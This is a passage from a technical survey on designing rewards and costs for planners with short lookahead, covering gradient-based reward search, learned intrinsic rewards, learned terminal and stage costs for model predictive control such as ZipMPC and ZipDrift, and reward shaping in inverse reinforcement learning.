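1. It plans to a fixed depth d with the current reward and gets a score Q_d(s, a) for each action.

2. It picks an action at random, with probabilities that favour high scores. This is the softmax rule, μ(a) = e^{τQ_d(s, a)} / Σ_b e^{τQ_d(s, b)}, where a larger τ makes the best action more likely.

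3. It works out how a change in the weights would have changed the probability of the chosen action: ∇μ(a)/μ(a) = τ[∇Q_d(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b)∇Q_d(s, b)].

4. It adds this gradient to a running record of recent decisions, z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a), where β is between 0 and 1.

5. It receives the objective reward r and updates the weights, θ ← θ + αrz, where α is the learning rate.

Step 3 needs the gradient of the planned scores, which the planner can compute as it plans:

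∇Q_d(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b*)

Here b* is the action the planner would choose in s′, and ∇Q₀ is φ(s, a). The gradient is therefore the discounted sum of the features the agent expects to encounter if it follows its plan. Depth starts at 0 for a planner that considers only its immediate reward, so depth d corresponds to H = d + 1.

One weight is enough for the corridor, a bonus θ for the first step right. Suppose the planner considers only its immediate reward, θ starts at 0, τ is 10, β is 0.9 and α is 0.01, and the record z starts afresh in every episode. The planner scores left at 0.1 and right at 0, so it goes right 27 per cent of the time. When it does, the gradient is 10 × (1 − 0.27) = 7.3. The objective reward of 1 arrives four steps later, by which time the record has shrunk to 4.8, so θ rises by 0.048. When the planner goes left, the gradient is −2.7 and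 the reward is 0.1, so θ falls by 0.003. On average, θ rises by about 0.011 per episode at first, and it passes 0.1 in fewer than ten episodes. From then on, the planner goes right more often than left.

The planner looks only one step ahead. The record z connects the late reward to the early decision, so the learning rule has a longer horizon than the planner it tunes. If β were close to 0, the rule would miss the distant reward too.

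Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge under certain conditions, typically to a local optimum, which may not be the best reward overall. They also prove that a table of rewards can make up for any error in the planner's model. If a designer wants the planner to give each action the score C(s, a), the reward

R(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) max_a′ C(s′, a′)

produces exactly those scores. The subtraction uses the planner's own model, so errors in that model cancel out.

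In one test, the foraging bird had a model without the walls between the corridors. Planners of every depth eventually reached the best possible return, which shows that a reward can make up for a bad model. But learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model, and the deeper planners were slower than the planner with d = 0, which doesn't use the model.

Deeper planning helped when the model was correct. When the reward used a few recency features instead of a full table, planners with depth d from 3 to 5 reached the best return faster than they did with the table. Planners with d below 3 never reached it, because the compact reward could not express everything they needed. A designer therefore has to balance how compact the reward is against how deeply the agent plans.

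The gradient is harder to compute for planners that sample. Sorg and colleagues handle Sparse Sampling by treating the sampled tree as part of the environment, and the convergence proof still holds. For UCT, they ignore that the reward also affects which paths the planner simulates, so the gradient is only approximate.

### Is the search worth its cost?

The computation used to search for a reward could instead be used to plan further ahead. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that the earlier experiments did not account for this. They distinguish weak mitigation, where a better reward exists, from strong mitigation, where the agent does better even when the search uses part of its own computing budget.

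Their agent has two parts. A planner chooses actions to maximise whatever reward it currently has, and a critic adjusts that reward to increase the objective reward. They compared this nested agent with an ordinary planner that spent its whole budget on planning with the objective reward. When the planners had a model to start with, the nested agent won if time was short:

| Task | Planner | Nested agent wins below |
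|---|---|---|
| Small foraging grid | exact, limited depth | 0.22 ms per decision |
| Larger foraging grid with pits | UCT | 8 ms |
| The same with dark rooms | UCT, wrong model | 2 ms |
| Taxi that delivers passengers | similar to UCT | 4 ms |

With more than 0.22 milliseconds in the small grid, the ordinary planner could look far enough ahead to do better, and at depth 11 it was optimal. The exact times depend on 2012 hardware, but the pattern agrees with the earlier finding that a better reward stops helping once the planner can plan far enough ahead.

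When the agent also had to learn its model, the nested agent won at every budget tested in both UCT foraging tasks. The bonuses made it explore more, which improved the model. In the taxi task, the critic had to change the reward as the situation changed, in effect setting subgoals such as reaching the passenger. A critic that looked for a single fixed reward did poorly there, and even the flexible critic failed when the planner was still learning its model.

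Another experiment used the board game Othello. The critic learned a weight for each square, and UCT used the weighted count of pieces as its reward. At the largest settings, the nested agent took nearly twice as long per move as the ordinary planner with the same number and length of simulated paths, but it still won more often when both had equal time. Both agents played 30,000 games per trial against one fixed opponent, so some of the learned weights may have suited only that opponent.

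Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, scaled the method up to 25 Atari games. They used the gradient method to train a neural network through UCT. The network took the screen as input and produced a bonus for each action. The bonus significantly improved UCT's performance in 18 games. In Q*bert, the average score rose from 2,706 to 47,599. A character that moves off the pyramid in that game falls for many time steps before losing a life, and the network learned to penalise the move itself.

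The bonus raised the planning time from about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues therefore gave ordinary UCT slightly more time than that and let it search either twice as deep or along twice as many paths. The learned bonus beat the better of these two in 15 of the 25 games and lost in the other ten. In Asterix, the deeper search scored 99,728 and the bonus scored 60,353.

This comparison leaves out the time spent on training, which ran for up to a million steps per game. At 0.3 seconds a step, a million steps take about three and a half days of planning. Training therefore saves time overall only if the designer uses the reward for a long time. For a single short run, deeper planning is probably the better choice.

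### Rewards for agents that are still learning

A planner's response to a new reward is immediate, but a learner's policy changes only gradually, through many updates. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, work out the effect of one update at a time. Let θ now be the policy's parameters and η the parameters of a learned bonus. The policy takes a step to increase the sum of the objective reward and the bonus:

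θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J_{objective + bonus}

The bonus then takes a step to increase the objective reward of the new policy, using the chain rule:

η′ = η + β (∇_θ′ J_objective)(∇_η θ′)

where α and β are learning rates. The last factor measures how a change in the bonus would have changed the policy update. If a larger bonus for some action would have pushed the policy towards more objective reward, the bonus for that action rises.

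They tested this on five simulated robots that received the objective reward only once every 20 steps, as a single total. Over ten runs each, the learned bonus significantly improved performance on four robots and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". On three robots, agents trained on the bonus alone did about as well as those that also received the objective reward. The bonus evidently contained information from the delayed reward and provided it at every step.

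On 15 Atari games, agents with the bonus scored higher than the ordinary agent in every game, and by more than 10 per cent in nine. This comparison favours the bonus, because Zheng and colleagues tuned two extra settings for each game and left the ordinary agent at its defaults. They also gave the agents equal experience but not equal computation, so the tests don't show whether the bonus would still help if computation were equal. All the agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so the results are evidence about delayed rewards and don't show that the method would help an agent with a low discount factor.

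The method itself has a short horizon because it adjusts the bonus according to the effect of a single policy update. It therefore gives little credit to a bonus that helps only after hundreds of updates, such as one that makes the agent practise a skill. The exhaustive search in the boxes experiment could find such a reward because it scored each reward over the agent's whole lifetime.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, reduce the problem by starting from a bonus f that a person has already written. The algorithm learns only how much weight to give it in each situation:

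surrogate reward = r(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

A weight z of 0 removes the bonus, and a negative weight reverses its sign. Hu and colleagues describe this as a two-level problem. The lower level trains the policy on the surrogate reward, and the upper level adjusts the weights to increase the objective reward.

They offer three ways to estimate how the weights affect the policy. The simplest gives the policy the weights as an extra input, which lets them compute the effect directly. Another traces the effect through the latest policy update, as Zheng and colleagues do. The third carries the effect forward through all earlier updates, which takes the most computation but partly addresses the short horizon of the search.

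One task was to balance a pole on a cart, with an objective reward of −1 when the pole fell and a bonus of 0.1 for pushing in the direction it leaned. In this and several simulated robot tasks, the algorithm used helpful bonuses and ignored useless ones. In some tests it turned a harmful bonus into a helpful one. This makes it safer for a designer to try a bonus that might not help.

### Two-level methods since 2025

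Recent papers make different assumptions about the lower-level agent. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the best bonus as the one whose optimal policy earns the most objective reward. This makes proofs easier but removes much of the original reason for changing the reward, because an agent that can find the optimal policy for any reward could use the objective reward without a bonus. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) is closer to the optimal reward problem, because it scores the policy that the lower-level algorithm returns, including its errors. It also allows for safety or resource limits, which that policy may satisfy only approximately.

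A reward can also fit its training environments too closely. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lower level trains the policy in one set of environments and the upper level chooses the reward by a separate validation score. Singh and colleagues had a similar aim when they scored each reward across many different agent lifetimes.

The reward can change while the agent learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) recomputes it in every round to suit the learner's current policy. In one example, the learner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The designer first gives the worst action the lowest possible reward, so the learner drops it, and then does the same with the second-worst action in the next round. Changing the reward repeatedly can also make the learner unstable, and Bahrpeyma lists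 how the speed of adaptation relates to the learner's stability as an open question.

Other researchers have changed how the search generates candidates. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) searches for the best way to combine several scores for each word fragment that a language model produces. Bayesian optimisation suits this problem because every trial requires a training run, and the method uses earlier results to choose what to try next. The paper considers only combinations that amount to potential-based shaping, which keeps the invariance guarantee but gives up the path dependence that general rewards allow.

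*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses language models to write candidate rewards, trains an agent on each and keeps the one whose agent scores highest. This is the optimal reward problem, except that the system also derives the scoring measure from a description of the task. That saves the designer work, but it removes the independent objective reward that every other method in this line of work uses to check its candidates. If the measure is wrong, the search will select a reward that produces the wrong behaviour, and the error won't show in the scores.

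## Learning costs for controllers that replan over a short window

Cars, trucks and robot arms that use MPC have to choose an action many times a second, which limits how far ahead they can plan. From the current state x₀, the controller looks for the actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} with the lowest total

Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} ℓ(x_i, u_i) + V_f(x_N)

The plan must satisfy the controller's model of the system and any constraints, such as a speed limit. As before, the controller carries out only u₀ and then replans. The stage cost ℓ applies at every step of the window, and the terminal cost V_f applies only to the state where the plan ends. In this setting, the objective and surrogate rewards become objective and surrogate costs.

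A designer can add foresight through the terminal cost or the stage costs. A terminal cost is equivalent to a leaf evaluation, so it does not correct mistakes the optimiser makes inside the window. Changing the stage costs can correct these mistakes, as the general rewards could in the maze experiments.

### Learning a terminal cost

The ideal terminal cost is V*, which here means the lowest achievable future cost. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, point out that V* has to use the same discount factor as the window, or the controller solves a different problem. They also cite a result by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas that planning with an approximate V* at the end of the window is equivalent to taking one step towards the true V* with Newton's method, a fast way of solving equations.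 The controller therefore usually acts better than its terminal cost alone would suggest, provided the optimiser finds the best plan in the window.

In one set of simulations, a truck drove among vehicles that reacted to it, using model predictive control (MPC) with a terminal cost supplied by a neural network trained by Q-learning. This combination had no collisions and the lowest cost of any configuration, including MPC with no terminal cost and the learned policy acting alone. In another comparison, *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) reports that a learned terminal cost reduced squared tracking error by 77 to 86 per cent across five runs, with the planning window unchanged.

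Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, learn the terminal cost in rounds:

1. They sample many starting states.

2. From each one, they solve a planning problem of T steps, with the current network as the terminal cost. In the first round, the terminal cost is zero.

3. They train the network to predict the total cost of each plan, and to output zero at the goal.

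In principle, each round lets the network account for T more steps, so 500 rounds with T = 5, as in the robot-arm experiment, cover 2,500 steps. The method uses no discounting, so staying at the goal must have exactly zero cost, or the long-run total cost would be infinite.

The first test used a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one swing. With the learned terminal cost, the controller swung it up using a one-step window, at a total cost of 4.57. Windows of 10 and 20 steps lowered the cost to 4.50 and 4.41. The small differences suggest that the network was already close to V* and the longer windows corrected some of its remaining error.

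The robot arm had to move back and forth between two targets with a thin rod between them, and its controller planned only half a second ahead. Without a terminal cost, the controller tried to move the arm under the rod, and the arm got stuck. With the learned terminal cost, it lifted the arm over the rod. Lifting the arm raised the cost faster at first, which is why the controller never did so without the terminal cost.

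When Jordana and colleagues turned the rod to angles outside the training data, the arm sometimes got stuck again. It still avoided collisions, because the controller enforced collision avoidance as a constraint and did not rely on the network for safety. The convergence proof for this kind of learning assumes that step 2 finds the best plan, but their solver follows gradients and can stop at a worse one. A larger T means fewer rounds but makes the solver more likely to stop at a worse plan.

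### Changing the costs along the window

A designer can also use a value estimate at more than one point in the window. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) adds a learned value at every point along a vehicle's planned path as well as at its end. The intermediate values add up, rather than cancelling as they do in potential-based shaping, so the controller favours paths that reach good states early.

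Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, went further and replaced the stage cost altogether. They applied the optimal reward problem to MPC by looking for the cost weights θ′ that minimise

E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} C(x_t, u_t(θ′)) ]

where C is the objective cost, T is the length of the whole task, and u_t(θ′) is the action the controller takes when it plans with the weights θ′. The sum covers what the car actually does, which can differ from every plan it made on the way.

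Their test used a driving simulator. The cost was a weighted sum of features such as speed, collisions, leaving the road and distance from each lane. The controller planned 5 steps ahead in tasks that lasted 15 or 20 steps. An evolutionary search drew sets of weights in batches, ran the controller with each set, and moved towards the sets with the lowest objective cost. It stopped after trying 85 sets.

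Jain and colleagues built three scenarios, each around a different fault in the controller:

| Fault | Behaviour with the objective cost | What the search changed | Fall in objective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short window | slows down behind a slow car | penalises the centre of the current lane | 86% |
| Local optimum | stays in the left lane, beside another car | lowers the collision penalty and raises the cost of being far from the right lane | 24% |
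| Ignored replanning | brakes and picks a lane too early | lowers the penalty for driving on the lane line and raises the one for driving slowly | 49% |

In the short-window scenario, the penalty for crossing the lane line falls within the car's five steps, but most of the benefit of driving faster comes later. With a penalty on the centre of the lane, staying there lowers the car's reward immediately.

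In the replanning scenario, a slow car ahead is about to move into one of two lanes, and the controller cannot predict which. MPC plans as if it had to carry out the whole plan, so choosing either lane risks a collision and it brakes, even though it could wait and choose the free lane later. With the surrogate cost, the car keeps its speed and stays between the lanes until the other driver moves. The new weights make waiting the lowest-cost plan, although nothing in the controller represents waiting for information.

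Jain and colleagues also tried a learned terminal cost in the short-window scenario. Used with the objective cost, it reduced the true cost of the drive by 60 per cent. Adding the surrogate stage cost raised the reduction to 80 per cent, which shows that a surrogate can improve on a terminal cost. They conclude that the two methods complement each other, but the surrogate alone had achieved 86 per cent, so the experiment does not show that adding a terminal cost to a surrogate helps.

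The search can also make up for a wrong model. When Jain and colleagues added a random crosswind that the controller's model left out, the search found weights that performed about as well as in still air. This works because the search scores each candidate in a simulator that includes the wind, while the controller plans without it.

These percentages all come from searches that used the same starting position for tuning and testing. To check for overfitting, Jain and colleagues varied the car's starting position and speed and tested the weights on 24 new starts. In the short-window and local-optimum scenarios, weights tuned on a single start still beat the objective cost. In the replanning scenario, weights tuned on fewer than five starts often did worse than the objective cost, and only larger sets gave a consistent improvement.

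### How a learned cost smooths out an obstacle

The local-optimum scenario shows how a surrogate can help an optimiser that follows gradients. The car is to the left of another car and has to move into the right lane. The best plan is to slow down and merge behind the other car, but the optimiser starts from a single plan and improves it in small steps. Some of the plans between the starting plan and the best one hit the other car.

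Suppose a single number y describes the plan. At y = 0 the car stays in its lane, at y = 1 it merges safely behind the other car, and plans near 0.5 collide. Let the cost be

(1 − y)² + c × e^{−50(y − 0.5)²}

The first term measures the distance from the right lane, and the second is the collision penalty. With c = 1, gradient descent from y = 0 stops at about y = 0.26, where the slope of the penalty cancels the slope of the first term. The cost there is 0.60, but at y = 1 it is almost zero. With c = 0.1, the cost falls all the way from y = 0 to y = 1, so the optimiser reaches the safe merge. Keeping c = 1 and multiplying the first term by 10 has the same effect. The search by Jain and colleagues changed both weights in these directions.

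The optimiser passes through plans that would cause collisions before it reaches its final plan, but the car never carries them out. Lowering a collision penalty is still risky, because the lowest-cost plan in another situation might cause a collision. The search rejects weights that lead to high-cost collisions from the starts it tests, but it doesn't protect against collisions from other starts. A designer can limit this risk by enforcing collision avoidance as a constraint, as Jordana and colleagues did.

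Changing the weights also has no effect where every feature is flat. On the continuous track, where the agent earned 1 at position 5 and 0 before it, multiplying the reward by a thousand would leave the gradient at zero. The designer has to add a feature with a slope, such as a penalty of (5 − position)². At position 3, lengthening any of the five steps reduces that penalty at a rate of 4. Jain and colleagues had already written features such as the edge of the road as smooth functions, so the search only had to find their weights.

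### Imitating a controller with a longer window

One fixed set of weights has to suit every situation the car meets. *ZipMPC* (Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a neural network to set new weights at every step. The paper applies this to racing, where the best line through a curve depends on curves further ahead.

The network receives the car's speed, heading and distance from the centre line, together with the curvature of the track as far as a long window would reach. It outputs corrections to a hand-tuned stage cost. Training repeats these steps:

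1. Pick a random state from which the long-window controller can find a valid plan.

2. Plan from there with the short window and the network's corrected cost.

3. Plan from the same state with the long window and the hand-tuned cost.

4. Compare the first few steps of the two plans, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.

The last step needs to know how a change in the cost would change the short plan. By the chain rule, with L as the squared difference and θ as the network's parameters,

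∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂plan) × (∂plan/∂cost) × (∂cost/∂θ)

The middle factor is the hardest to compute because the plan comes out of an optimiser. Suppose the controller picks one number, u, to minimise ½qu² + pu. At the minimum, qu + p = 0, so u = −p/q, and u changes with p at a rate of −1/q. If q = 2 and the long-window controller picks u = 1, training moves p towards −2. Rickenbach and colleagues apply the same principle to whole plans by approximating the problem around its solution with a quadratic one and differentiating the conditions that hold at the optimum.

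This approach resembles inferring a cost function from an expert's demonstrations, except that the expert is another controller whose cost function is known. The designer needs enough computing power to run the expert controller during training, but the car doesn't have to run it.

The table shows results for a simple car model and for one that includes tyre forces. Each step lasts 0.03 seconds, and the last column gives the average computing time per decision.

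| Car model and window lengths | Lap time: short, ZipMPC, long (s) | Computing time: short, ZipMPC, long (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 5 and 25 steps | 9.10, 8.39, 8.29 | 60, 61, 287 |
| Tyre forces, 12 and 45 steps | 20.36, 12.82, 9.89 | 132, 133, 704 |
| Tyre forces, 6 and 45 steps | no finish, 12.82, 9.89 | 65, 66, 704 |

In the last row, ZipMPC completed at least 80 per cent of its laps, while the short-window controller completed none. The network adds only about a millisecond of computation. With this general-purpose solver, even the short windows took longer to solve than the 30 milliseconds between steps, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

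With the simple model, the hand-tuned cost would need a window of slightly more than 15 steps to match the lap times ZipMPC achieved with 5. With tyre forces included, it would need between 18 and 25 steps to match ZipMPC's 12, well short of the 45-step window ZipMPC was imitating.

Rickenbach and colleagues also trained a network to copy the long-window controller's actions directly, with no optimiser. In the 5-step and 25-step comparison, the network's error on single plans was lower than that of a fixed, tuned correction to the short controller's cost function. But the network never completed a lap, while the tuned controller completed one in 8.96 seconds. A small error on each plan evidently does not guarantee good driving. ZipMPC's optimiser accounts for the car's dynamics and the track boundaries at every step, whatever its network outputs.

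ZipMPC with the simple model finished within 0.04 seconds of the long-window controller on two tracks it had not trained on. With a model that included tyre forces, it closed 72 per cent of the gap between the short-window and long-window controllers on the training track, but only 49 and 35 per cent on the new ones. ZipMPC also worked on a 1:28 scale car without retraining. With a window of 10 steps, the ordinary controller got stuck in the third corner, while ZipMPC finished the lap and beat the 25-step controller it had imitated, partly because it computed faster.

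A follow-up, *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to cars that sense the track only through a camera. The long-window teacher is given the true track during training, while the short-window student gets noisy and partly hidden measurements. The student's network has a memory, so it can use parts of the track that have left the camera's view. On new tracks, the student approached the teacher's lap times with over 90 per cent less computation per step.

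Training a controller to imitate one with a long window takes a lot of computation, because every update requires solving several planning problems. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this. The method records a simulated humanoid robot as it walks, then adjusts the stage costs, the terminal cost and the model until the controller's predicted cost for the recorded actions matches the long-run cost that followed. The terminal weights grew considerably during training, which is consistent with their role of representing later costs. Over six trials, average tracking error fell by only 1.3 per cent, and the peak error after a push fell by 4.8 per cent.

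### Passing on the left or on the right

ZipMPC's network gives one answer in each situation, which is a problem when two different answers would work. Suppose a slower car is ahead, beyond the short window. A sideways correction of −0.5 to the cost prepares the car to pass on one side, and +0.5 prepares it to pass on the other. If half the training examples use each value, always outputting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while always outputting 0 gives only 0.25. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0, which sends the car straight at the slower one. In general, the mean of the examples minimises squared error, even when the mean is a bad choice.

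In *ZipDrift*, Zhang (2026) measured how often this matters, using the simple car model on a straight track with a short window of 5 steps and a long one of 30. In 53 per cent of the situations, there were good corrections on both sides and bad ones in between. The long-window controller usually found a plan for each side. When it did, the two plans differed in cost by less than 0.5 per cent about half the time, so tiny details can determine which side the controller demonstrates.

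The harm this does depends on how consistently the expert chooses. Zhang trained a network on the best correction for imitating the expert, a long-window controller, in each situation. The network crashed in 0.5 per cent of test situations when the expert always took the lower-cost side, and in 16.5 per cent when the expert chose randomly between sides with nearly equal costs. These figures come from one training run and 200 situations.

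ZipDrift produces several candidate corrections instead of a single answer, and it does not use an expert. For each training situation, Zhang runs the short-window controller with 65 different corrections and records how much progress it makes and whether it crashes. A generator network then learns from these examples. Training pulls each of its outputs towards corrections that performed well, most strongly towards nearby ones, and pushes the outputs away from one another. As a result, the outputs tend to gather on both sides of the obstacle rather than between them.

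For each driving decision, the generator produces eight corrections. A second network, the critic, predicts the cost of each, and the controller plans with the one whose predicted cost is lowest. Training needs no gradients through the optimiser, so it can use the same solver and hard constraints as the finished controller.

Zhang tested corrections made up of eight numbers in 1,000 new situations, with five training runs per method:

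| Method | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned short-window cost | 28.3% |
| Single answer, learned from a consistent expert | 3.4% |
| Critic picks from eight random corrections | 2.1% |
| Critic picks from eight proposals by a mixture density network | 0.76% |
| Critic picks from eight proposals by ZipDrift | 0.74% |

A mixture density network, an older method, describes the good corrections with a few bell curves, in this case two. It did as well as ZipDrift, so most of the benefit comes from proposing several good corrections and choosing between them. ZipDrift's individual proposals were better, though. In a further test that Zhang specified in advance, using a single proposal led to a crash in 8.7 per cent of cases with ZipDrift and 13.2 per cent with the older method, and ZipDrift needed four candidates instead of eight to get below 1 per cent.

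More candidates did not always help. In the same test, ZipDrift's crash rate rose from 0.46 per cent with 8 candidates to 1.12 per cent with 64, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad correction that the critic rates too favourably.

Zhang's car also chose its correction once and kept it for 2.4 seconds. ZipMPC chooses a new one at every step. A generator that did the same might switch sides halfway through a manoeuvre. Zhang suggests making each choice depend on the previous one, but has not tested this.

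### A body with 700 muscles

*Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies cost tuning to a much larger system, a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles. The controller plans only 0.3 seconds ahead. To keep the search manageable, it chooses target positions for 37 major joints, and a simpler controller computes the muscle signals that move the body towards them.

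Wei and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to tune the weights in the cost function. The human model's walking speed rose from 0.79 to 1.24 metres per second. An ostrich model, which started with the human model's weights, went from 0.90 to 2.08. For a football kick, the search tried 100 sets of weights in about five hours. MPC needs no training, so each new cost function takes only minutes to try. The reinforcement-learning method they compared against needed at least a day to learn standing or walking with a single reward.

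Some of the gain in walking speed may come from giving speed more weight than posture, balance and direction, which the original cost also covered. The higher speeds therefore do not measure how much the search made up for the short window.

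## Learning the reward from an expert's behaviour

ZipMPC could imitate its expert because the expert was another controller with a known cost function. When the expert is a human driver, the designer sees only what the driver does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the states, actions, transition probabilities and a record of the expert's choices, and looks for a reward under which those choices are optimal.

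Many rewards meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere fits any expert, because it makes every policy optimal. Less trivial rewards can also fit the same expert, and an agent with short lookahead may behave very differently depending on which one it receives.

### All the rewards that fit one expert

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the complete set, which they adapt from earlier work that assumed a known discount factor. A reward R makes the expert's policy optimal exactly when it has the form

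R = −B̄ζ + (E − γP)V

V is any function of the state, and ζ is a penalty of zero or more for each action. B̄ removes the penalty from the actions the expert takes, E copies V(s) to every action in s, and P averages V over the possible next states. For an action the expert avoids, the formula becomes

R(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

The formula follows from the definition of optimality. Let V(s) be the return from following the expert. An action the expert avoids can be worth at most V(s), so its value is V(s) − ζ(s, a), where ζ(s, a) ≥ 0. An action's value is also its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting these two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives the formula.

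The term (E − γP)V is potential-based shaping with the potential −V. Every reward that fits the expert's behaviour therefore consists of penalties for the actions the expert avoids, plus shaping.

In the corridor, suppose the expert goes right and γ is 0.9. These rewards all fit:

| Reward | ζ for left | V | Left | First step right | Last step right | Choice at H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
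| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Sparse | 0.556 | V* | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | left |
| Advantage | 0.556 | 0 | −0.556 | 0 | 0 | right |
| Plain penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | right |

The advantage of an action is its value minus V, the value of the best action in that state. The sparse reward and the advantage include the same penalty and differ only in the V terms. An agent that plans all the way to the end goes right with either reward, but an agent that looks one step ahead goes right only with the advantage.

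The telescoping sum shows why. Over H steps, a plan's return under any of these rewards is

V(s₀) − γ^H V(s_H) − (discounted penalties along the way)

The middle term lowers the score of plans that end in states with a high V. This does no harm to a planner with a full horizon, because the term vanishes. For a short-horizon planner with the sparse reward, it removes exactly the future value beyond its horizon. If the penalty for going left stays at 0.556, a planner with H = 1 goes right only when 0.9 × V(next) is below 0.556, so V(next) must be below 0.618. Under the sparse reward, V(next) is 0.729, so the planner doesn't go right.

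Setting V to zero and using positive penalties works at every lookahead depth and discount factor, because only the expert's actions avoid a penalty. The expert's choices don't determine how large the penalties should be, so a reward of −1 fits as well as −0.556. But such a reward is little more than a copy of the expert's policy. It gives no information about how to act in states where the designer never saw the expert act, and it can mislead an agent if the environment changes.

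### Adding a potential after IRL

A designer who already has a reward from IRL can keep it and add a potential that makes planning easier. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, call this planning-aware reward shaping. Their potential is

Φ(s) = ½ [max_a Q_rand(s, a) + V*(s)]

where Q_rand(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting at random. The designer estimates V* from the expert's trajectories and Q_rand from additional trajectories of random actions.

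The formula comes from the other meaning of effective horizon, the depth of search that an algorithm needs before it can rely on random play. A known bound on this depth grows with

Q_rand(s, a) × V*(s) / Δ(s)²

where Δ is the gap in Q_rand between the best action and the next best. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from Q_rand and V* but leaves Δ unchanged. The numerator becomes [Q_rand − Φ] × [V* − Φ], which is smallest when Φ is halfway between the two values. However, the numerator is then negative unless the values are equal, and the bound takes its logarithm, which does not exist for a negative number. The potential is therefore better regarded as a sensible guess than as the proven optimum.

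In the corridor, random play after a first step right still reaches the goal, so Q_rand for going right equals V*(start). The formula then gives Φ = V* at every square, and the shaped reward is the advantage. In a task where random play almost never succeeds, Q_rand is close to zero and the potential is about half of V*. Half of V* would still lead a planner with H = 1 to go right in the corridor, since it would compare 0.328 for going right with 0.1 for going left. If the left end gave a reward of 0.4, the same planner would go left, although going right is worth 0.656.

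Cooke and colleagues tested the potential on a 5 × 5 grid with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Averaged over 500 training runs of 50,000 steps each, DQN reached the best return faster with the shaped reward than with the original one. They also ran a standard IRL algorithm on the optimal policy and gave DQN the resulting reward. Although that reward had the same optimal policy as the other two, DQN failed to optimise it and got stuck in a state away from the goal.

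As Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, the test used the exact V*, which already solves the task. The method also adjusts the reward only once, after IRL has finished. By then most of the computation is done, because many IRL algorithms solve a new reinforcement-learning problem for every reward they consider. Cooke and colleagues suggest updating the potential inside that loop but have not tried it. DQN learned faster with the potential, but it used a discount factor of 0.99, so this result does not show how much the potential would help a planner with a fixed short lookahead.

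*EvIL* (2024) addresses part of the problem by also learning a shaping term after IRL, but without estimating V*. An evolutionary search trains an agent with each candidate shaping term and favours the terms that give the largest area under the learning curve. The curve tracks the reward that IRL recovered, since the expert's true reward is unknown. The search is a version of the optimal reward problem in which the candidates are limited to potentials.

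### Removing the shaping so that the reward transfers

A designer may instead want to use the learned reward somewhere else. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the shaping for this purpose. Their algorithm, AIRL, trains a policy and a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the policy's actions from the expert's. It repeats these steps:

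1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records what it does.

2. The discriminator trains on these records and the expert's. Its estimated probability that a step came from the expert is D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), where f is a learned score and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action.

3. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).

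If the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is D = ½. Then e^f equals π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. AIRL assumes that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value. Under that assumption, f is the advantage.

The advantage is exactly what a planner with H = 1 needs, but it depends on where each action leads. Suppose someone swaps the two actions at the start of the corridor, so that "left" now leads towards the large prize and "right" to the small one. The advantage still penalises "left". A sparse reward attached to the prizes themselves remains correct, but a short planner cannot see the large one. The table shows which prize each agent reaches:

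| Agent and reward | Original corridor | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Looks all the way, sparse reward | large | large |
| Looks all the way, advantage from the original corridor | large | small |
| H = 1, sparse reward | small | small |
| H = 1, advantage from the original corridor | large | small |
| H = 1, sparse reward plus shaping recomputed with V* | large | large |

The two aims conflict because V carries information about the environment's transitions. A planner with a short horizon needs that information in its reward, but a reward meant for other environments must not contain it. The designer can meet both aims by transferring the unshaped reward and computing a new potential in each environment where the agent will act.

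To separate the two parts, Fu and colleagues write the score as

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

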